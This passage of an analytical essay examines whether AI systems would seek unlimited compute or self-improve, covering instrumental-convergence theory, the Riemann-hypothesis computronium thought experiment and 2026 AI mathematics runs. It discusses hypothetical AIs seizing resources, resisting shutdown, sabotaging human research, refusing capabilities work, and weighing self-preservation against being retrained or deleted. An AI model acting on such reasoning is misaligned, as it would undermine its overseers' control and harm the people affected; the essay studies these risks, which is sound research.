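For example, in the hardest version of the 1,000-hour task from the last section, two doublings of speed cut the total to 550 hours, but a third raised it to 825. Suppose the agent has to finish within 900 hours. Making three doublings promotes this goal compared with making none, but not compared with making two.

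Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. He also suspects that any such reasons to acquire them would be very weak.

A defender can answer the first point by supplying the comparison, as Tarsney's definitions already do by always comparing one option with another. But the comparison they support is between having more compute and being in the same position with less. An agent that has to spend time or money on compute is choosing between more compute and something else it could use.

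### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney tries to defend what is true in instrumental convergence. He models an agent as a maximiser that moves through a tree of choices and chance events. The agent's power at any point is the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. His only assumptions about its goals are that it prefers some outcomes to others, that no outcome is favoured in advance, and that no pattern of preferences is ruled out.

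If one position allows everything another allows and more, no agent of this kind does worse in the more powerful position, and some do better. If the extra range extends in every direction, every such agent does better and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that the mathematics is elementary, but replies that it still shows when an agent would take risks or make sacrifices for power, and that it also applies to more specific goals such as survival.

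Real choices rarely have this form, because nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney therefore tries broader definitions, including one that resembles Turner and colleagues' rearrangements. But he also proves that no definition can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, an agent could have the power to rule out one of them, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. Or it could have the power to favour one, giving it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The agent's expected score depends on how easy it is to please:

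| Agent | Power to rule out one outcome | Power to favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An onlooker cannot tell which power an agent would prefer without knowing how many outcomes it is happy with. An agent happy with most outcomes wants protection against the bad one, but an agent happy with only one wants to make that one more likely.

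An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find that chance attractive unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required a very large sacrifice. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may help us predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having. AI systems in 2026 are much closer to this second situation.

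An agent might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that, to someone who knows nothing about its preferences, the agent is equally likely to like or dislike power, so the overall tendency to seek it might remain. The argument depends on that ignorance. If developers have trained a system to avoid taking resources without permission, an observer has a reason to think dislike more likely, though perhaps not to be certain of it.

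### Compute, self-improvement and trained systems

These results bear less directly on self-improvement than on survival, partly because the proofs assume an optimal agent. Such an agent already chooses the best action available, so it has nothing to gain from thinking faster or reasoning better. It could still use compute as a resource, as a mathematician's assistant might to produce more digits of pi. But Omohundro's chess robot would seek compute mainly because it cannot yet find the best move, and theorems about optimal agents do not cover that motive.

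Turner and colleagues come closest to showing a motive for self-improvement in an appendix on agents that are not optimal. Their example has five end states, two of which are extremely hard to find. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward of 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the best of the three easy states, it can expect 3/4, and once it can reach the best of all five, 5/6. So an agent does gain power by getting better at choosing. But the agent in this model cannot choose to improve its own skill, so the model cannot show how often an agent would do so or what it would give up in exchange.

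Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the same gap. They leave it to future models of agents with limited reasoning to represent incentives to acquire computing power. Their own model could represent such an incentive, for instance with an agent that can normally act once every hundred turns but can act more often after it acquires certain resources, but they call this kind of solution somewhat ad hoc.

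Tarsney is the most explicit about compute, listing it with money and energy as an all-purpose resource that might extend an agent's power in every direction, though he says this involves "quite a bit of idealization". He also covers self-improvement that helps an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. The argument here is close to Irving John Good's theorem that free information never makes a maximiser worse off in expectation, because it can always ignore what it learns. Self-improvement is rarely free, so the theorem does not directly cover most cases of it.

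Even an agent that needs a great deal of compute may not try to own it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish being well placed to achieve a goal from controlling resources that humans need. They imagine an AI that calculates digits of pi. It might seize chip factories, but it might do better to maintain a healthy economy that can make chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. They conclude that nobody should be confident either way without knowing the AI's goal and the means available to it.

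None of these results implies that an agent would seek compute without limit, and limited goals weaken even the preference for more options. Suppose the agent at the fork wants only an acceptable ending, and two of the three end states are acceptable. A is acceptable in two-thirds of cases, and then the left path is as good as the right. The right path is better only when A is the unacceptable state.

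It is also doubtful that trained systems resemble agents with random goals. Developers choose what to reward, and Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. He also warns against assuming that a system's goal is whatever its training rewarded, since what it learns may be quite different. In later work, which Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that training with different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, so most choices of reward would still produce power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

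The goals that training produces are not random, but they are not necessarily safe either. Training could give a system a strong aversion to taking compute that nobody offered it, or it could give the system a goal such as raising a company's profits, which more resources can nearly always help it achieve.

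## Whether a task with an end can call for endless computation

The objection that nobody needs unlimited compute is about tasks that end, so it is compatible with the view that a goal such as raising profits always leaves a use for more. Its first premise is that every task people want done needs only a finite amount of compute. This seems right for translating a book, but it is less certain when nobody knows beforehand how much work a task will take, or when the system can never be sure that it has finished.

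### The machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to the hypothesis, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. Knowing where these points lie helps mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are.

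In an old thought experiment, a very capable machine is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, and everyone dies. In some versions, it converts only the Earth. Writers usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him, in slightly different wording. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Bostrom discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

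The machine in the story fills the solar system with chips, though nobody asks it to, because a bigger search is more likely to find a proof and nothing in its goal discourages using more chips. The story works because the question can be stated in one sentence, but that sentence doesn't show how much work the answer needs. The agent in the speed-doubling example could calculate when to stop improving itself because it knew how long its task was, but this machine doesn't know how long its search will take.

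For some questions, there may be no finite amount of computation that is enough. Suppose a program tries to settle a mathematical statement by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. If a proof or a disproof exists, the program will find it after a finite, though perhaps very large, number of steps. If neither exists, it will run forever. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that can't be proved or disproved from those axioms. No general method can identify all of these statements in advance. So it is false that every task a person might set needs only a finite amount of computation.

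Nobody pays for an unlimited search. People ask for a week's work, or a million dollars' worth. But that limit comes from the person paying, not from the task, so it protects people only if the machine stays within it.

### Exactly one million paperclips

A maximiser told to make exactly one million paperclips could still check its work more than necessary, even though making paperclips seems easier to limit than proving theorems. Bostrom argues that because it might have miscounted or have false memories, it would quite possibly always expect to do better by continuing, and by building more infrastructure, than by stopping.

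Whether the agent would keep checking forever depends on how much each check reduces its utility. Suppose an agent has made its paperclips and puts the chance of a mistake at 1 per cent. Each check finds and repairs nine in ten mistakes, so it cuts the remaining chance of a mistake tenfold. Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and each check subtracts 0.0001.

| Checks made | Chance of error left | Gain from the latest check | Expected value after paying for all checks |
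|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.9989 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.00009 | 0.99969 |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 0.000009 | 0.999599 |

The second check gains nine times what it costs. The third gains slightly less than it costs, so the agent should stop after two. More generally, if *p* is the chance of error that remains, each check divides it by *k*, and each costs *c*, another check is worthwhile only if

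*p*(1 − 1/*k*) > *c*

If each check used a tenth of the resources, the agent would make only one more. Even if a check uses resources worth only a trillionth of the value of success, the agent stops after ten checks. If checks use no resources, the agent always has reason to make another, because each one raises the chance of success, from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, without bringing it to 1. Otherwise, it checks endlessly only if the resources used per check keep falling as fast as the benefit.

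Bostrom's agent may be able to keep recounting its paperclips with almost no loss to itself, because it cares about nothing else. A person who recounts paperclips all evening loses time for other things they value, but the agent can turn a mountain range into counting machines without losing anything it values, unless doing so endangers the paperclips.

The calculation also assumes that each check catches mistakes the others missed. A flaw in the agent's counting software might corrupt every recount in the same way. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of such a flaw, a billion recounts will not bring the doubt below one in a million. This limits what simple repetition can achieve, which helps the objection. But it also gives a maximiser a reason to stop recounting and build something new, such as different instruments or a computer of another design, which could take far more resources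 than recounting.

### Deadlines, budgets and good-enough standards

Asking a maximiser for a fixed quantity thus does not determine how much compute it will use. Gallow instead considers a goal limited in time, where an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Making itself smarter or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery, so the agent has good reason to do neither.

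Asking for milk "as soon as possible" makes the agent hurry until the milk arrives, but it doesn't end the task. The agent may still have a slight doubt about whether it delivered the milk. If a check revealed a failure, it could go back to the store, and by its own standard late milk is better than none.

Checking helps a maximiser only while it can still fix the problems it finds, so it has no reason to keep checking once a deadline has passed. If an agent has to deliver milk within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes it has either succeeded or failed, and no later check can change the outcome.

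A maximiser with a deadline will still use whatever compute it can get before then, and a deadline ten years away leaves plenty of time to get some. An agent that is still running after the deadline, and cares about nothing else, might also look for a way to change the past, however small the chance that physics allows it. Switching the agent off at the deadline would prevent this.

An agent with a recurring task has another reason not to over-verify. Suppose it has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. After thousands of recounts, there might be one chance in a billion that this year's total is wrong. Seizing the world's resources to count again might carry one chance in a million that people fight back and end production for good. The expected loss from the seizure would then be at least a thousand times the expected gain. An agent with a one-off task has less to lose, because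 once it has made its million paperclips, resistance can't change the fact that it made them.

This protection weakens as the agent becomes more powerful, since resistance is then less likely to succeed. A yearly target with no final year also gives the agent a lasting reason to defend its factory and supplies, and to keep people from switching it off.

A milder kind of time limit is discounting, which means valuing results less the later they come. An online essay, *Prediction*, argues that an AI system beyond human control would turn the Earth into a giant computer to pursue any goal without a time limit. On this argument, the system would do best to raise its own intelligence first, for as long as doing so improved its plan, which could take millions of years. One commenter objected that a system that discounts the future would not wait so long. The author conceded that discounting might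 defeat the argument in some cases, but replied that filling the universe with some product would be so much more valuable than filling the Earth with it that even a high discount rate would justify waiting.

That reply applies only to open-ended goals. An agent that already has a 99 per cent chance of meeting a limited goal can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If waiting would reduce the goal's value by more than 1 per cent, the agent should act at once. However, discounting does not give it a reason to stop checking afterwards. A late repair is worth less than an early one but still worth something, so further checks would still be worthwhile if they had no drawbacks.

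People usually limit the effort spent on a task. A client buys ten hours of a lawyer's time, or a company rents chips for a week. Developers could write such a limit into an agent's goal, but its effect would depend heavily on what counts as effort. An agent that may use only 100 hours of its own computing time could write a second program to do the work. If the chips' owner enforces the limit instead, the wording of the goal matters much less, but the limit fails if the agent can get chips elsewhere. Under either kind of limit, a maximiser with no better use for its allowance will use all of it, even if the last hour helps very little.

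The remaining option is to change how the agent chooses. A satisficer might accept any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. In the paperclip example, it would reach that standard after one check and could stop there, even if further checks had no downside. Stuart Armstrong's short post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) identifies a weakness in this approach. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well as the satisficer, so turning itself into a maximiser would also meet the standard, and nothing in the satisficer's rule counts against that plan.

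It is too strong to say that a satisficer would "want" this, though, because it is indifferent between all plans that are good enough. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, it will seldom redesign itself to make paperclips, because simpler plans will come up sooner. The danger is greater when a task is so hard that no ordinary plan is good enough but building a maximiser is. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was such a task for most of the hypothesis's history.

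### Pursuing a goal without maximising

Most of these difficulties arise for maximisers, but a system can pursue a goal without maximising. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that perfect maximising takes more computation than any physical system could perform. Every real system that pursues a goal is therefore what she calls a pseudo-agent, which works towards the goal without taking every opportunity to reach it.

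Grace imagines a range of such systems, starting with a thermostat. A better one might also control the windows. A system near the far end would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A household robot close to the thermostat end might run on a huge number of fixed rules, each specifying how to move in a given situation. It could tidy a house reliably but would never try to improve itself, because none of its rules would lead it to consider it. She adds that even a true maximiser might have an easily satisfied goal, or might care only about the near future.

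Grace doubts that the market will push systems all the way to being maximisers. If maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something less thorough. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But she acknowledges that there is also an incentive in the other direction, because a system that works out its own strategy saves its owner the trouble.

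For the hardest tasks, the second incentive is probably stronger. Grace says that nobody should expect her rule-following robot to discover new and strange routes to its goal, but a system would have to find such routes within mathematics to solve an open problem like the Riemann hypothesis. It might still be no more inclined than the robot to look for extra chips.

### What the problems took in 2026

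In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces.

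Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

Claude did almost the opposite of what the thought experiment describes. Sumner's later contributions were mostly messages like "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude get past its doubts that it could achieve anything. Claude also ran a limited number of checks on its partial result. Subagents reviewed the proof, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it. Claude then wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist examine it.

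A much larger effort followed in September, when OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar award. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in unusual detail.

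On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They told some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new result. They also used Codex, another AI tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

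About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude had used in August, and about 300 billion across all the problems.

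OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. The actual cost could be quite different, because OpenAI used an internal model with unknown running costs.

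Compute went to the hard problem, much as the thought experiment suggests, but people directed it there. Solving the easier fluid problem led OpenAI's researchers to use more compute, and a month later the company released hundreds of further mathematical results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of these came from a single prompt. This continued demand fits the worry that people will keep thinking of harder things to ask for.

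### The proof and its checkers

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

People were more closely involved in this proof than in OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right situation in which to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. Marcus (2026) describes a collaboration over months in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* and argues that current AI could not have found the proof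 alone. Alpöge's account supports the claim that his guidance mattered, but it cannot show that no system would have found the proof without it.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure he used. Whatever the amount, people could supply it in 2026 without turning a planet into computing hardware.

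The checking is much better documented, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, which rely on standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

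The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code passed. One independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof. After about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" and certified the result.

Some doubt remained even then because, as Williams notes, the proof could still be wrong if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. The volunteers had reduced this risk by using checkers of different designs, which was sensible because repeated checks with the same design would share its flaws. They certified the proof once it met four criteria that a mathematician had published the week before. A satisficer would also stop at that point, whereas Bostrom's agent would have kept looking for ways to reduce the remaining doubt.

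Some people took the proof as an alarm because the Riemann hypothesis had featured in warnings about AI for so long. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that progress will be fast but considers it lucky that superhuman research came before AI systems could act with broad independence in the world. They disagree about how dangerous these systems are, which does not settle whether a finite task would lead such a system to gather compute forever.

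The results of 2026 are reassuring on that narrower question, at least for today's systems. AI systems completed some of the hardest well-defined tasks known, in runs that ended. The known costs were large for a mathematics department but small for a technology company. In the one case with a detailed record of a system's attitude to its task, people had to urge the system to keep working.

The 2026 runs do not refute the argument about maximisers, because they did not test an agent that meets its conditions. Under that argument, an agent has a reason to continue if it cares about only one result, can check and repair that result without losing anything, and can get more hardware. OpenAI kept its agents isolated and monitored, gave them a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one, and decided how many of them would run. Even an agent that wanted more chips would have had no easy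 way to get them. Claude gave up readily, which suggests that it was not a maximiser, but developers could train a later system to persist, since persistence helps with hard problems.

A budget also makes it hard to tell whether a system had finished or would have kept checking forever, because either way it stops by the time the money runs out. Cases where agents kept working after they had the answer are therefore more informative about what a system would do if nobody stopped it.

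## Reasons an AI might have not to improve itself

In the examples so far, agents stopped improving themselves because the next improvement took more work than it saved, but the examples assumed that an improved agent would still pursue the same goal. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark asked whether anyone would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. He used the comparison to support Omohundro's view that an AI would try to keep its goals as it became more capable. An agent that can't be sure of keeping its goals, however, has the simpler option of not improving itself.

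Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks most AI systems that could improve themselves would choose not to. He drafted *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* in May 2023 and published it a year later. He argues that self-improvement would usually be against the AI's interests, not that it would be technically difficult. When he writes about an AI's fears, he means that a system pursuing a goal would act as if it had them.

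People often use "self-improvement" for three different things, and his argument fits some better than others. An AI can run the same program on more or faster chips, change itself (for instance, by training on new data), or build a separate system. Retraining and building both produce a successor whose goals may differ from the original's, whereas adding chips may leave the goals unchanged.

### Why a successor might threaten its maker

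Salib assumes that instrumental convergence holds, that a very capable system could have almost any goal, as Bostrom argues, and that it is hard to give a system the right goal. He points out that none of these assumptions depends on the system's maker being human. If a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel, the new system may start by dismantling the hardware its maker runs on.

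An AI that gives its successor the same objective as a precaution may still end up competing with it. The AI seems able to copy its objective, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, because its developers wrote it as code. But if the objective counts only the paperclips that the AI itself makes, the successor's copy will count only the successor's paperclips, and the two systems will compete for the same metal. Salib expects most objectives to be self-centred in this way, since rewarding a system whenever anyone in the world makes a paperclip would teach it very little.

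The AI might instead tie the successor to the same objective, so that a single score covers them both. This ends the competition, but it doesn't help if the AI has learned to pursue something other than its score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, a system learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. The objective rewarded only opening chests. When the experimenters put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

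Training an AI to make paperclips might produce one that cares about bending metal. If its successor is trained on the same objective and discovers that casting is more efficient, training will reward the switch, and the first AI will get less of what it wants. To prevent this, the first AI would have to pass on its real goal, which nobody wrote down and which is spread across billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret.

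Salib thinks an AI that changes itself has the same problem. If it retrains and comes out preferring casting, that is as bad for its original goal as a rival taking its metal. Whether the retrained system is still the same AI doesn't matter, because the AI has to judge the outcome by the goal it has when it decides whether to retrain. It also can't count on reversing a mistake, since the retrained system would want to keep its new goal.

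Even exact copies carry some risk. An AI could make millions of them to work in parallel, but they would compete if their goals were self-centred. Large groups also do things that none of their members intended, as Salib says of companies and governments.

### Whether the AI would see the danger in time

An AI will hold back only if it recognises this danger and cannot yet remove it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI might become able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor, which here means making the successor share the AI's own goals.

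| Order of arrival | What Salib expects | His initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves as far as possible without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
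| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The rating for "recognise, align, improve" is hard to defend. By the time this AI can improve itself, it can already align the result, so it has no more reason to wait than the AIs in the two rows below it. Salib treats these three orders alike later in the paper.

He considers "recognise, improve, align" by far the most likely order. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expert skill in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because aligned successors are probably a small minority of the capable ones it could build. People seem to fit this pattern. Most can understand the risk when a film like *Terminator 2* presents it,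 few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment.

Salib adds that if alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, people would probably solve it soon too, which would be good news. But an AI that can align a successor with itself is not necessarily aligned with people, who would still need to solve their own version of the problem first.

The weakest part of this step is the link between recognizing the danger and acting on it. GPT-4 could already explain the danger when Salib wrote, including the danger that one AI poses to another. But a system can explain a risk without taking it into account when it acts. It might spend months designing better models without considering what they would mean for its own goals. Salib's argument covers only systems that apply what they know about the risk to their own decisions, and he warns that people might build narrow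 tools for improving AI that never do this.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

An AI that would rather not improve itself may do so anyway if it expects others to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models this as a game between two parties. He has companies and countries in mind, but two AIs could face the same choice. Each party gains 1 if it starts recursive self-improvement, but each start does expected damage *r* to both.

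If the damage adds up, a party gains 1 − *r* by starting, whatever the other does. When *r* is 3/4, both therefore start and each ends up with −1/2, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for any *r* between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is above 1, a party that starts also harms itself, so neither has a reason to start.

The result changes if a second start adds no damage, perhaps because one disaster would ruin everything anyway. With *r* at 3/2, a party that expects the other to hold back should also hold back, since 0 is better than −1/2. If it expects the other to start, it should start too, since −1/2 is better than −3/2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib suspects that AI development may have this form, which he thinks is somewhat easier to resolve than a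 prisoner's dilemma.

He also thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because the first systems able to improve themselves would be few, identical copies could predict one another's choices, and other systems might show each other their code. AIs might also sabotage human research by adding bugs or corrupting data, partly because better models would make them obsolete.

Salib notes that showing code helps only if the other side can understand it. This is a problem for his argument, because AIs that could understand one another's code well enough to verify a promise might also understand a successor's code well enough to check its goals. They would then have much less reason to avoid improving themselves.

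David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges future AI systems to decline such work. In the discussion below it, one participant recalls a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the result. Another replies that a real AI might reason, as developers do, that if it refuses, some other company's AI will go ahead. A third thinks AIs would find it easier than people do to agree to hold back, because people race partly out of uncertainty about the danger, and more capable AIs would be less uncertain. Since people play the AIs in exercises like these, the refusal is evidence that the argument persuades people who imagine themselves in an AI's position, but it is much weaker evidence about trained systems.

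### Gans's paperclip maker

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already used economics to argue for a narrower kind of restraint. He imagines an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A person of strength *s*, between 0 and 1, owns resources *f*(*s*). A paperclip-making AI begins with no strength but can acquire it, and reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*). The AI then has

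∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*y*</sup> *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

The integral is everything that people weaker than *y* own. Gaining a little more strength is worthwhile as long as the next person the AI could overpower has more resources than the extra strength requires. If this is true at every level of strength, the AI continues until it is stronger than everyone and has taken everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one whose goal is power. That AI would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would use all the resources for its own goal, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore never switches it on.

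The paperclip maker does use research specialists, such as one that works out how to turn wood into metal for paperclips. These specialists can't seize anything, so the paperclip maker can always withhold resources from them. Gans's model therefore gives an AI a reason not to create a stronger rival, but no reason to stop improving its technology. The paperclip maker could even use a specialist in AI design if the specialist's work didn't lead to a system that could take resources by force.

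The paperclip maker might try to give the power specialist the goal of handing over any resources it takes. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain it had gained enough power, so it might keep gathering resources that the paperclip maker wanted for paperclips. This is the over-verification problem again, but here the endless checking harms another AI.

Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but considers two of its assumptions open to dispute: that an AI can improve only through narrower specialist models, and that it cannot solve alignment. Gans acknowledges that his result depends on the first assumption. He leaves open whether a single AI could gain power while keeping its original goal, in which case it would have no rival to fear.

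Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a way around the second assumption in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, builds versions of itself that are smarter in one field "while being lobotomized so as to follow orders", as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story isn't proof that this would work, but it illustrates how much Gans's conclusion depends on specialists having goals that their maker can't control.

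### When the risk is worth taking

Salib's argument shows that a successor is risky, but an agent may still accept a risk if it has enough to gain. Suppose an AI has a chance *a* of achieving its goal as it is. A successor that shares the goal would have a chance *b*, and the probability that it does share the goal is *q*. If a successor with any other goal would achieve nothing the AI wants, building one now is better than never building one only if

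*q* × *b* > *a*

An agent that is already 99 per cent sure of making its million paperclips should refuse to build a successor unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that the successor would share its goal. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem should accept much worse odds. If an aligned successor would have an even chance of solving it, the agent should build one as long as the chance that it is aligned is more than 2 per cent. An agent with an open-ended goal compares amounts instead of chances. If an aligned successor would make a thousand times as many paperclips as the agent would, a maximiser should build it even if the chance that it is aligned is only one in 500.

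So the danger of losing its goal mainly deters an agent that has little to gain from improvement anyway. Salib's best answer is that an agent that loses little by waiting does better to study alignment first and raise *q*. But an agent stands to lose more by waiting if it has rivals or may be replaced. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or delete it next month has a very small *a*, and might take a chance on almost any successor.

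Raising *q* may also be easier for an AI than for people, because it can run experiments on copies of itself and may have access to the training process that produced it. One reply to Manheim's essay points out that the best available methods for building a capable AI researcher would be the ones that had just produced this AI, so they may be well suited to making similar systems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs of roughly human ability could start by building a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust.

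Small steps reduce the risk of each change but require more changes. If each of the 49 generations in Chalmers's hundredfold gain carried a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal, the chance of keeping it throughout would be 0.99<sup>49</sup>, or about 61 per cent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a theoretical analysis in which an agent that chooses imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, although limited knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. Checks between steps would help only if the AI could tell when its goal had begun to change.

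An AI that does notice the danger may not mind being replaced. If it wants only paperclips, it loses nothing by being destroyed as long as its successor makes more of them, and Salib agrees that such an AI might gladly accept replacement. Manheim puts more weight on survival, arguing that today's models are "not actually self-improving" but creating the systems that their developers will replace them with. That gives an AI a reason to refuse only if it values its own continued existence or has a goal that it must carry out itself, such as personally bending metal.

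Salib's argument is weakest when the AI only gains compute. He accepts that better hardware would be a limited and fairly low-risk improvement. But he replies that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that running far faster could change its priorities. For example, a human mind that was sped up enormously would find the physical world frustratingly slow and might come to want different things. However, an AI that rents or takes existing chips doesn't need a factory, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change what it wants.

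One could defend the argument by limiting "self-improvement" to changes that might alter an AI's goals, but the argument would then not apply to most ways of gaining compute. An AI could refuse to create any successor and still gather chips without limit. Fear of successors might even lead it to want more chips, because checking a successor's goals could take a great deal of computation.

### The predicted plateau and AI research in 2026

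Salib predicts from his argument that once AI systems reach roughly human ability, progress should level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way", because they will want to solve alignment before going any further. People could use the pause to solve alignment first, or waste it by advancing AI themselves.

AI systems now do much of the work that he expected them to avoid. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. In one project, Claude agents spent 800 hours studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

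Conitzer tried something similar as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, the AI became, in his word, "excited", and tried all kinds of changes. It showed no reluctance, but this wasn't much of a test, because the new model was far weaker than the AI and posed no threat to it.

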